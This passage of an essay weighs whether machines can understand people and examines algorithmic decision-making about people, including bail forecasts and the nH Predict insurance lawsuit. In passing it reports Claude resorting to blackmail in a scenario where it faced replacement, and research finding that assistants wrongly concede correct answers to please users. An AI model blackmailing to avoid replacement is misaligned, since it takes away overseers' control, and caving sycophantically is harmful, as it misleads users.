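2. Only something to which things matter can grasp what matters to others.
3. Things matter only to something that can lose what it has.
4. Computers have nothing to lose.
5. Therefore computers do not understand people.

This argument concerns what a machine stands to lose, so it differs from the argument that machines can't understand feelings they have never had. Heidegger's version of the third premise would be that only beings with limited time can care about anything. That seems too strong, because Homer's Zeus can't die but still weeps for his mortal son Sarpedon. Zeus does have something to lose, so his case is consistent with the weaker premise given here.

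The fourth premise is plausible but hard to prove. A company can delete a language model, and Claude resorted to blackmail in a story where it was about to be replaced. But nobody has shown that deletion would be a loss to Claude in the way that a death is a loss to the person who dies or the people who loved her.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and Haugeland suggested a way to test it. According to Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI*, he imagined translating an account of an embarrassing episode into German, and thought the translator would have to understand the embarrassment. Suppose a guest at a party asks a woman, "When are you due?" and she replies, "I'm not." The usual German question is closer to "When will it be time?", and "I'm not" doesn't answer that. The translator has to realise that the woman isn't pregnant and find a reply that leaves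 the guest just as mortified.

Current language models can do this kind of translation competently. Lemelin accepts that they meet the language challenges that programs in Haugeland's day could not, but thinks Haugeland's argument applies to them even more strongly. On this reading, giving a damn means taking responsibility for what one says in the course of a limited life. It changes everything else a mind does, so engineers couldn't supply it by adding a "care module" to ChatGPT.

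This protects the argument but makes it less informative. In 1979, not giving a damn was supposed to explain why computers couldn't handle ordinary language. Now that they mostly can, a defender of the argument has to name another failure that not giving a damn explains, or accept that the dispute is only about caring.

### Machines that look after themselves

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) based a biological version of the argument on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range they need to survive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings in this theory as signals that something needs repair. Ordinary robots have little use for such signals because their bodies are rigid and durable. Man and Damasio proposed building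 machines from soft, vulnerable materials and having them monitor and maintain themselves. They predicted that these machines would have equivalents of feelings and work better in a wider range of environments.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested the second prediction on a small scale. A program learned to name handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which determines how much each new example changes the program, stood in for a vulnerable body. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program could "ingest" the digit it had just read. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate a little, and those from 0 to 4 lowered it. The program tried both the old and new rates on recent images and kept whichever gave more accurate results. The researchers repeatedly swapped the labels during learning, so that every 0 might now count as a 9.

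An ordinary program with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one when the labels stayed the same. When two labels were swapped every 100 images, it did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating program kept learning.

That is an advantage in a changing world, but it may have little to do with vulnerability. In the published outline of the method, the learning rate changes according to the program's guess at the digit, and only if the change would have helped on recent images. A misread digit therefore does the program little harm. One could equally call it a program that tunes its own learning rate, and Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods of doing so. The experiment also provides no evidence on the first prediction, because it did not test for feelings.

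Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, went on to ask what would make a self-maintaining agent help another. In their simplest simulation, both agents can be fed or hungry, but only one has food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. The agent learns to keep its own "drive" low. This is 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. In some versions, the researchers added half of the partner's drive:

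drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

A fed agent with a hungry partner then has a drive of 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55. Passing the food lowers this to about 0.08 if the agent stays fed. Without the added term, passing food does not benefit the agent and risks leaving it hungry.

| Can the agent see whether its partner is hungry? | Does its partner's hunger raise its drive? | What it learned to do |
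|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely share |
| Yes | No | Rarely share |
| No | Yes | Share often, whether or not its partner was hungry |
| Yes | Yes | Share mainly when its partner was hungry |

The agent in the second row had perfect information about its partner's hunger and still kept the food. This supports the common-sense view that one can know about another's need without being moved by it. But it doesn't support the claim that a machine must have something at stake before it can represent such a need, because this agent received the information directly and would have had it even with nothing at stake. The formula also doesn't depend on a body. A programmer could add the same term to the goals of a program that never gets hungry, as an instruction to keep the partner fed.

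The experiment suggests a danger in building machines that look after only themselves. Man and colleagues acknowledged this danger and suggested also giving such machines empathy.

### Internal embodiment

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied similar ideas to models that handle pictures as well as words. They distinguished external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which they defined as a lasting model of one's own internal state. A robot arm gives a model some of the first but none of the second. A version of their paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2026, and McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, announced it for the University of Southern California. (UCLA Health's announcement uses "internal embodiment" more loosely, for both kinds together.)

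Their main evidence comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People see a person at once. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, described one such picture as a constellation. Later models recognised an upright figure, but as of October 2025, turning the picture by 20 degrees confused all three models in the demonstration.

Kadambi and colleagues think people recognise these dot figures because they know how it feels to move a body. Yet they also report that newborns, who have had very little practice at moving, can recognise them. Gemini also improved between versions without having a body, and the researchers expect better training to remove such failures. The models' failures to recognise the figures are therefore weak evidence that they need anything like hunger or tiredness.

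A better test would have to vary internal embodiment itself. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving a model simulated energy and temperature that it must keep in balance, even when this conflicts with its task, and then seeing whether it responds to another agent's distress. As of their 2025 preprint, nobody had given such a model internal embodiment in the biological sense. Researchers would also need two models that were identical except that only one had such needs. They could then ask both about Ruth's father to test whether internal embodiment affects understanding.

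### The religious version

Catholic writers give a different reason for thinking that machines do not share the human condition. In their tradition, a person is a unity of body and soul, made by God for relationships with others and with him. Understanding belongs to the whole person, so a machine that matched every human answer would still lack it. In the encyclical *Dilexit Nos* (2024), Pope Francis wrote that no algorithm could capture the nostalgia people feel when they remember using a fork to seal the edges of pies they made with their mothers or grandmothers. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) added that real empathy includes understanding another person's silences. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, also defended humanity in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

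Francis probably meant that the nostalgia belongs to somebody who was once a child in the grandmother's kitchen, and no description could show otherwise. If "capture" only means "describe", he was wrong, because a language model can easily describe the pie, the fork and the kitchen, and explain why a grown man might cry over them. The remark about silences is easier to test, since researchers could check whether a model notices that a widow has written three pages about the funeral without mentioning her son. Noticing this would not refute the religious view, which rests on beliefs about what a person is rather than on a prediction about what machines will fail to do.

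### Representing mortality without being mortal

Functionalists doubt that a system has to be mortal to represent mortality, just as a map of the Alps doesn't have to be steep. If understanding death means being able to explain why people fear it, try to delay it, and make wills and quarrel over them, then a system's understanding depends on what information it has and how it uses it.

Leo Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), which Heidegger cited in a footnote, illustrates what this reply may leave out. Ivan, a judge, learned at school that Caius is a man, all men are mortal, and therefore Caius is mortal. He has always thought this true of Caius but not of himself. When he falls fatally ill, he realises that it applies to him too. He already knew the fact but had failed to grasp something about it.

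But Ivan had been mortal all his life, so being mortal isn't enough for understanding mortality. In the story, the difference is also visible in how people treat him. Ivan's family and doctors act as if he were merely unwell, which torments him. His servant Gerasim admits that he is dying and holds up his legs to ease the pain. Gerasim is young and healthy, and has only the ordinary knowledge that he too will die one day.

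Defenders of the argument could look for cases where models miss indirect remarks about dying. Suppose a man with a few weeks to live writes, "They've given me an appointment in March." Someone who has only grasped that Caius is mortal might congratulate him on the date or offer to help him plan the journey. Someone who understood better would notice that he doesn't expect to live until March, and give him a chance to say so. If models kept missing such remarks when people with the same facts did not, functionalists would have to explain why. But if a model caught them as reliably as Gerasim, it would be harder to say what it fails to understand because it isn't mortal.

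### Understanding lives one hasn't lived

Another reply is that historians and novelists often understand people whose lives were nothing like their own. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895). His account of a frightened young soldier was so convincing that some veterans assumed he had served, and one claimed to have been with him at Antietam.

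Arendt thought distance from a life can help someone understand it. On her view, a storyteller or historian looking back usually understands an action better than the person who performed it, because its meaning depends on consequences that the person couldn't see. Ruth's father, for example, may never learn that she became a teacher because of something he said to her when she was nine.

But historians and novelists can draw on other experiences, as blind people do when they reason about colour. Crane said that he had learned about the rage of conflict on the football field, where he could be injured or lose. A historian of the plague who has never been in danger of catching it still knows what it is to be afraid for a child. To find out whether understanding people requires such experience, we would need a historian who understood them but had nothing to lose, and the only candidates are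 machines.

### What letters and novels record

Language models can learn from Crane's novel, Tolstoy's story and many private letters, which record the human condition in far more detail than any log of behaviour. In his last known letter, written in November 1820, the poet John Keats told a friend that he felt he was already "leading a posthumous existence". He ended by saying that he could scarcely say goodbye, even in a letter, and that he had "always made an awkward bow". He was 25 and died of tuberculosis three months later. A behavioural record of that November would show an ill man in Rome who ate little and seldom went out, but not that he made a small joke about his manners because he couldn't bear to say goodbye.

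The written record has gaps. Infants leave no written accounts, and people with advanced dementia leave few. People who are exhausted or very ill write less than healthy people, and for most of history most people could not write at all. As a result, people who give help have recorded dependence much better than the people they help. A model's training data may include far more accounts by daughters of washing an elderly father than accounts by fathers of being washed.

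Memoirs are also biased, because a memoirist knows how the illness or the marriage turned out and arranges the earlier chapters to fit. Søren Kierkegaard remarked that people understand life backwards but have to live it forwards. Ruth's father doesn't know how his illness will end. A model trained mainly on finished stories might be too quick to impose a storyline on an unfinished life, and might tell him that this difficult time will bring him closer to his daughter. Diaries and unanswered forum posts might correct the bias, since people wrote them without knowing how things would turn out.

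Researchers could test whether having had something similar at stake helps in understanding someone who is ill. They could give models diary entries written during real illnesses, ask what each writer most needed to hear, and compare the answers with what the writer said at the time. People who had been ill and people who hadn't could answer the same question. If it does help, the people who had been ill should do best. If the models matched them, reading would seem to have made up for much of what models lack.

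### Standing by what one says

Haugeland's idea of taking responsibility suggests another failure to look for. If Anita promises Ruth's father that she will be back on Thursday, she has a reason to keep her word, because she would otherwise lose his trust and perhaps her self-respect. A chatbot that promises to be there for him loses nothing if the company shuts it down the next day. Such a chatbot might also give up its opinions too easily, since it has nothing to lose by being wrong or contradicting itself.

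In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this fault in AI assistants, which often wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned correct answers. A simpler explanation than the lack of a stake is that the human raters who help to train assistants sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Different training might therefore fix the fault without giving the model anything to lose. Having a lot to lose also doesn't reliably make people stand firm. A junior doctor who is sure that the consultant has the dose wrong may keep quiet to protect her career.

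## Judging systems that decide about people

Courts, insurers and employers use behaviour predictors to help decide who waits for trial in jail, how long a patient stays in a nursing home and who gets a job interview. A common argument against this has two premises:

1. A fair decision about a person must respond to her reasons and circumstances.
2. A system trained on records doesn't grasp her reasons and circumstances.
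3. Therefore such a system should not decide about her.

The nurse who lost her job for reporting falsified drug records shows why people find this convincing. A scoring system would count the dismissal and the late rent against her, and her explanation would not change her score.

But the first premise is too broad, because many fair decisions ignore people's reasons. Examiners mark scripts identified only by number, so they never learn that a candidate was up all night with a sick child, though exam boards usually let candidates report this separately. A pension office starts paying everyone at the same age. These rules protect people, since an official who weighed everyone's reasons might favour his friends. The premise is more plausible when a decision blames somebody or depends on individual needs. It would be unfair to sack a nurse without hearing why she acted as she did, or to send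 an old man home without asking whether he can climb his stairs.

The second premise is roughly true of most behaviour predictors. Nobody could tell Ruth's love from Martin's fear of gossip by looking at a log of visits, and thousands of facts about each American child left most of the variation in their grades unexplained. The premise is less clearly true of a language model that has read the nurse's own account.

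Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if someone else could decide more fairly. The alternative to a formula is often a tired official who has ten minutes to read the same file. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century, and the experts have usually done no better.

### Experts and formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would reoffend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 reoffended.

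Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. The table shows how often each forecast was right.

| | "Will keep parole" | "Will violate parole" |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" when they liked, while Burgess's method made a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and about a dozen similar studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He concluded that a statistical rule would do at least as well as an expert who had the same information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the later studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. According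 to Recht, experts were substantially better in fewer than 6% of the 136 comparisons.

Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a man will violate parole. He thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, like what would help that man. Somebody also has to gather the information, perhaps by talking to the prisoner, before a formula can combine it.

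Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose a share *q* of the people with a certain record keep parole. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of doing so, and the penalty is the square of the gap between *p* and what happened (1 for keeping parole, 0 for violating it). The average penalty for the group is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

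which is smallest when *p* = *q*. So the best forecast for anyone in the group is the group's own success rate, and a table of past cases provides a good estimate of that as long as the future resembles the past. If 80 out of 100 men with the same record keep parole, a forecast of 0.8 for each gives an average penalty of 0.16. A psychiatrist who is certain that 80 particular men will succeed and 20 will fail, but has chosen them no better than at random, can expect a penalty of 0.32.

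This helps explain why confident experts do worse on average accuracy. It doesn't show that average accuracy is the right standard for every decision. Recht points out that a man before a parole board cares more about his own case than about the average.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. A formula based on his past Fridays would still give a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who has seen his cast would put the chance near zero.

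But experts also see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose a psychiatrist correctly picks out 10 of the 20 men who will violate parole. If she gives those 10 a probability of 0 of keeping parole and everyone else 0.8, the average penalty falls from the table's 0.16 to 0.096. If she also wrongly picks out 10 men who would have kept parole, the penalty rises to 0.192, which is worse than using the table alone.

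Meehl's solution was to count how often experts were right when they declared a case to be different, and to ignore those who still did worse than the table. That is sensible for hunches, but it is less useful when the exception is so unusual that nobody has a track record with it. It is also often unnecessary, because the exception can be checked directly. We can believe an X-ray of the professor's leg without knowing how well his doctor predicts cinema visits, and we can check the nurse's explanation against the ward's drug records. A decision-maker can therefore take account of individual circumstances without relying on intuition, provided that someone asks about them and checks the answer.

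### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually has to decide whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Mullainathan says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which he wrote with Jon Kleinberg and others, compares judges with an algorithm using records from New York City.

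The records covered what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on cases reaching judges more or less by chance, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. An algorithm can then pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them, and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released.

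The algorithm did much better than the judges. Judges had released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed a court date. In their main analysis, the researchers defined "crime" as missing court. They estimated that following the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to about 42% without increasing crime.

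The second estimate is the best argument against the view that fairness requires a human decision. If it is even half right, many people sat in jail, away from their jobs and children, because a person misjudged the risk they posed, and they could reasonably have preferred to have the formula decide.

These results came from simulations, though, not from courts using the algorithm. Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm didn't account for, such as avoiding violent crimes rather than missed appointments. The researchers tested several of these possibilities and still found gains. But they couldn't test every reason a judge might have, for example that the defendant was the only person who could look after his mother.

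### What a forecast leaves undecided

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that even accurate forecasts are often a poor basis for decisions. They use "predictive optimization" to mean systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and somebody uses the prediction to make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, lending, hiring and child-welfare investigations.

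Their first objection is that predicting an outcome is different from intervening to change it. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is moving to another city and the other because he is failing, but extra teaching would help only him. Setting a high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend may itself make that more likely. Supporters of prediction have compared such decisions to carrying an umbrella, which requires only a weather forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but Wang and colleagues found no decisions about people that were really like this.

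A model can learn the opposite of what a doctor needs to know. In one set of hospital records, patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk of returning to hospital than others. They did well because doctors had put them in intensive care. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of the low forecast would have removed the cause of the low risk.

Wang and colleagues list six further problems:

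- The label may be a poor proxy, as when an algorithm used cost of treatment in place of illness.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is later used on.
- Much of what happens to people is hard to predict at all.
- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, and adjusting the algorithm leaves the causes in place.
- Giving people a real chance to challenge decisions costs time, which uses up the savings that made the system attractive.
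- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

A proposal for sharing out donated kidneys illustrates the last of these. It would have ranked patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Younger patients would usually have ranked higher, so someone whose kidneys were failing would have had less reason to look after them.

Companies may also exaggerate how well their tools predict. In 2017 the healthcare technology company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One measure of such a tool is the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study of the tool in use found 0.63.

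Wang and colleagues conclude that systems that decide about people should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They would demand the most from developers when a public body decides, when the person can't go elsewhere, or when the decision imposes a burden such as jail. They acknowledge that their evidence is uneven. For a life-insurance tool, it is partial or circumstantial on all seven problems they raise. Some of the problems also apply to human judges.

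Still, Wang and colleagues' first objection applies to the bail study, which compared two ways of choosing whom to jail and left out ways of helping defendants get to court. If a defendant is likely to miss court because he has no bus fare or has forgotten the date, the court could send him a ticket or a reminder. Ranking defendants by risk won't reveal that he needs either, but asking him what might stop him coming probably would. When places really are limited, Wang and colleagues suggest that published rules or a lottery among everyone who qualifies may be fairer than a ranking presented as more accurate than it is.

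### Judges who can be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft this year could be on trial next year, with the neighbour's cousin on the jury. They think this possibility gives judgment a sense of "there but for the grace of God" and makes it a form of self-rule. Their objection to robot judges is therefore that robots don't stand trial, regardless of how accurately they judge.

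This reason for keeping human judges would remain even if machines made better decisions. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role reversal makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

The role-reversal account fits a jury better than a professional judge. A magistrate with a large private income may hear eviction cases for thirty years with no prospect of losing his own home. A critic could also reply that role reversal is valuable for what it produces, such as restraint and public control over those with power, and might not be necessary if other arrangements produced these equally well under machine judges. That reply will not satisfy a defendant who thinks that only someone who could be punished has the standing to punish him.

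Language models can be used to test part of the claim about mercy. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, an experiment that 31 American federal judges had already taken. The case was an imaginary appeal by a man convicted of war crimes. The versions varied in whether they portrayed him sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Instructions meant to make it behave more like the judges failed.

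It isn't clear whether the judges or GPT-4o did better, since many people would not want a war criminal's charm to help him. GPT-4o may have recognised what was sympathetic about the man but given it no weight in the verdict. The experiment suggests that replacing judges with such a model would change the outcomes of cases in ways that a test of legal knowledge wouldn't detect. But one imaginary appeal can't show how newer models would treat a tenant or a frightened witness.

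People may also refuse to accept a machine's decision however good it is. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which people considered human judges fairer than AI ones. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report two experiments that found such a gap. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. It seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether it understood the person's perspective.

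That is a little surprising, given how much of the public argument is about understanding. But the participants were judging descriptions of other people's cases, and someone who has just lost custody of a child may care more about whether the judge understood. People's sense of fairness is also an unreliable guide to whether a decision was fair, since a hearing can reassure them even if nothing they say there affects the result.

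### The nH Predict case

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth.

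The case concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth tool. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

Such an estimate can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on a patient's care. Suppose five patients with similar records needed 10, 14, 17, 21 and 38 days. The average is 20, which is useful for planning how many beds a nursing home will need. If an insurer stops paying on day 20, two of the five lose care they still need. The patient who needed 38 days may have lived alone, up a flight of stairs that her record didn't mention.

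The plaintiffs allege that the companies used the program "to deny medical care coverage in violation of the terms" of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average for each employee's patients, an employee could keep one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

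Many headlines have given the tool a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that patients who appealed against a denial won about 90% of the time. They also say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can't tell from this how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The low number of appeals is also no evidence that the other patients were content, since some were probably too ill to appeal or didn't know they could.

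UnitedHealthcare told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make its coverage decisions, using the criteria of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. It said that staff use the AI tool to suggest what care patients should receive and to help families plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, told Becker's that the tool isn't used for coverage decisions and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

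According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that where naviHealth had processed the request, Medicare plans overturned 97% of the skilled nursing care denials that patients appealed. This is strong evidence that something was wrong with the appealed denials, but it doesn't show whether the tool, the staff or missing paperwork caused them.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to deal in good faith go ahead, because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

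On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including records of whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts to support their request to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, shows the two sides still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence. By then no court had decided whether nH Predict had cut anybody's care short.

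### What the law requires

Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a 2024 US federal rule that AI should not be the sole basis for denying care. Medicare has begun a trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states. The agency in charge says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records that would show how the trial works.

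The European Union's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, partly because the scientific evidence for reading emotions from faces and voices is weak. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Under the European Commission's guidance, for example, a call centre may not monitor its employees' voices for anger. The ban doesn't cover customers' voices, software that judges mood only from written text, or systems that detect physical states such as pain and tiredness.

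The Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. A reviewer who risks discipline whenever she departs from a forecast has no real power to override it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

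Until then, Europeans have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

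Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company that sells forecasts in Europe therefore can't always escape Article 22 by pointing out that its client makes the final decision.

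In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

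An explanation can help someone correct a mistake, such as another person's debt on her file, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider a circumstance the system never recorded. Article 22's right to give one's own point of view comes closer to guaranteeing this, though a company can still listen and leave its decision unchanged.

### Five questions to ask

Wang and colleagues offer a list of 27 questions for anybody who wants to build or challenge a predictive system. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, also propose questions, based on whether a system measures what it claims to. The evidence on experts, formulas and testimony suggests a shorter list:

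1. Does the task need a forecast, or an understanding of this person?
2. What does the label stand for?
3. Can the person add her own account?
4. Does her account ever change the outcome?
5. Who answers for mistakes?

For nH Predict, the answer to the first question depends on how the insurer uses the tool. Telling a family that most patients like their father stay about three weeks requires only a forecast, and Meehl's evidence suggests that a formula would probably give a better one than a doctor's guess. Deciding that the father must leave on Thursday requires someone to find out whether he can get out of a chair and who will be there if he falls.

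The label appears to be the length of earlier patients' stays. If some of those patients left because an insurer had stopped paying, the tool's forecasts would partly reflect insurers' past decisions but be presented as medical need. Shorter stays could then produce shorter forecasts, which would shorten stays further. The documents the court has ordered the company to produce might show whether this happened. A better label would be whether patients were managing at home a month after they left.

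Patients can add their own account by appealing, and appeals often succeed. But an appeal comes after the decision, when a man of 91 with a broken leg may already be paying for his own bed. The insurer could ask for his account before it sets a date to stop paying. That account would still have little effect if staff had to stay within 1% of the forecast, so a regulator could check how often a patient's or doctor's account had led to a stay much longer than projected. If that almost never happened, the forecast was probably determining the decisions, even if a person signed them.

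UnitedHealthcare says its medical directors are responsible for its denials. If so, they should be able to give a reason for each denial that is based on the patient and not just on the projected number of days. The lawsuit may establish whether they could do so for Lokken. If his estate wins, it may recover some of what the family spent on his care.
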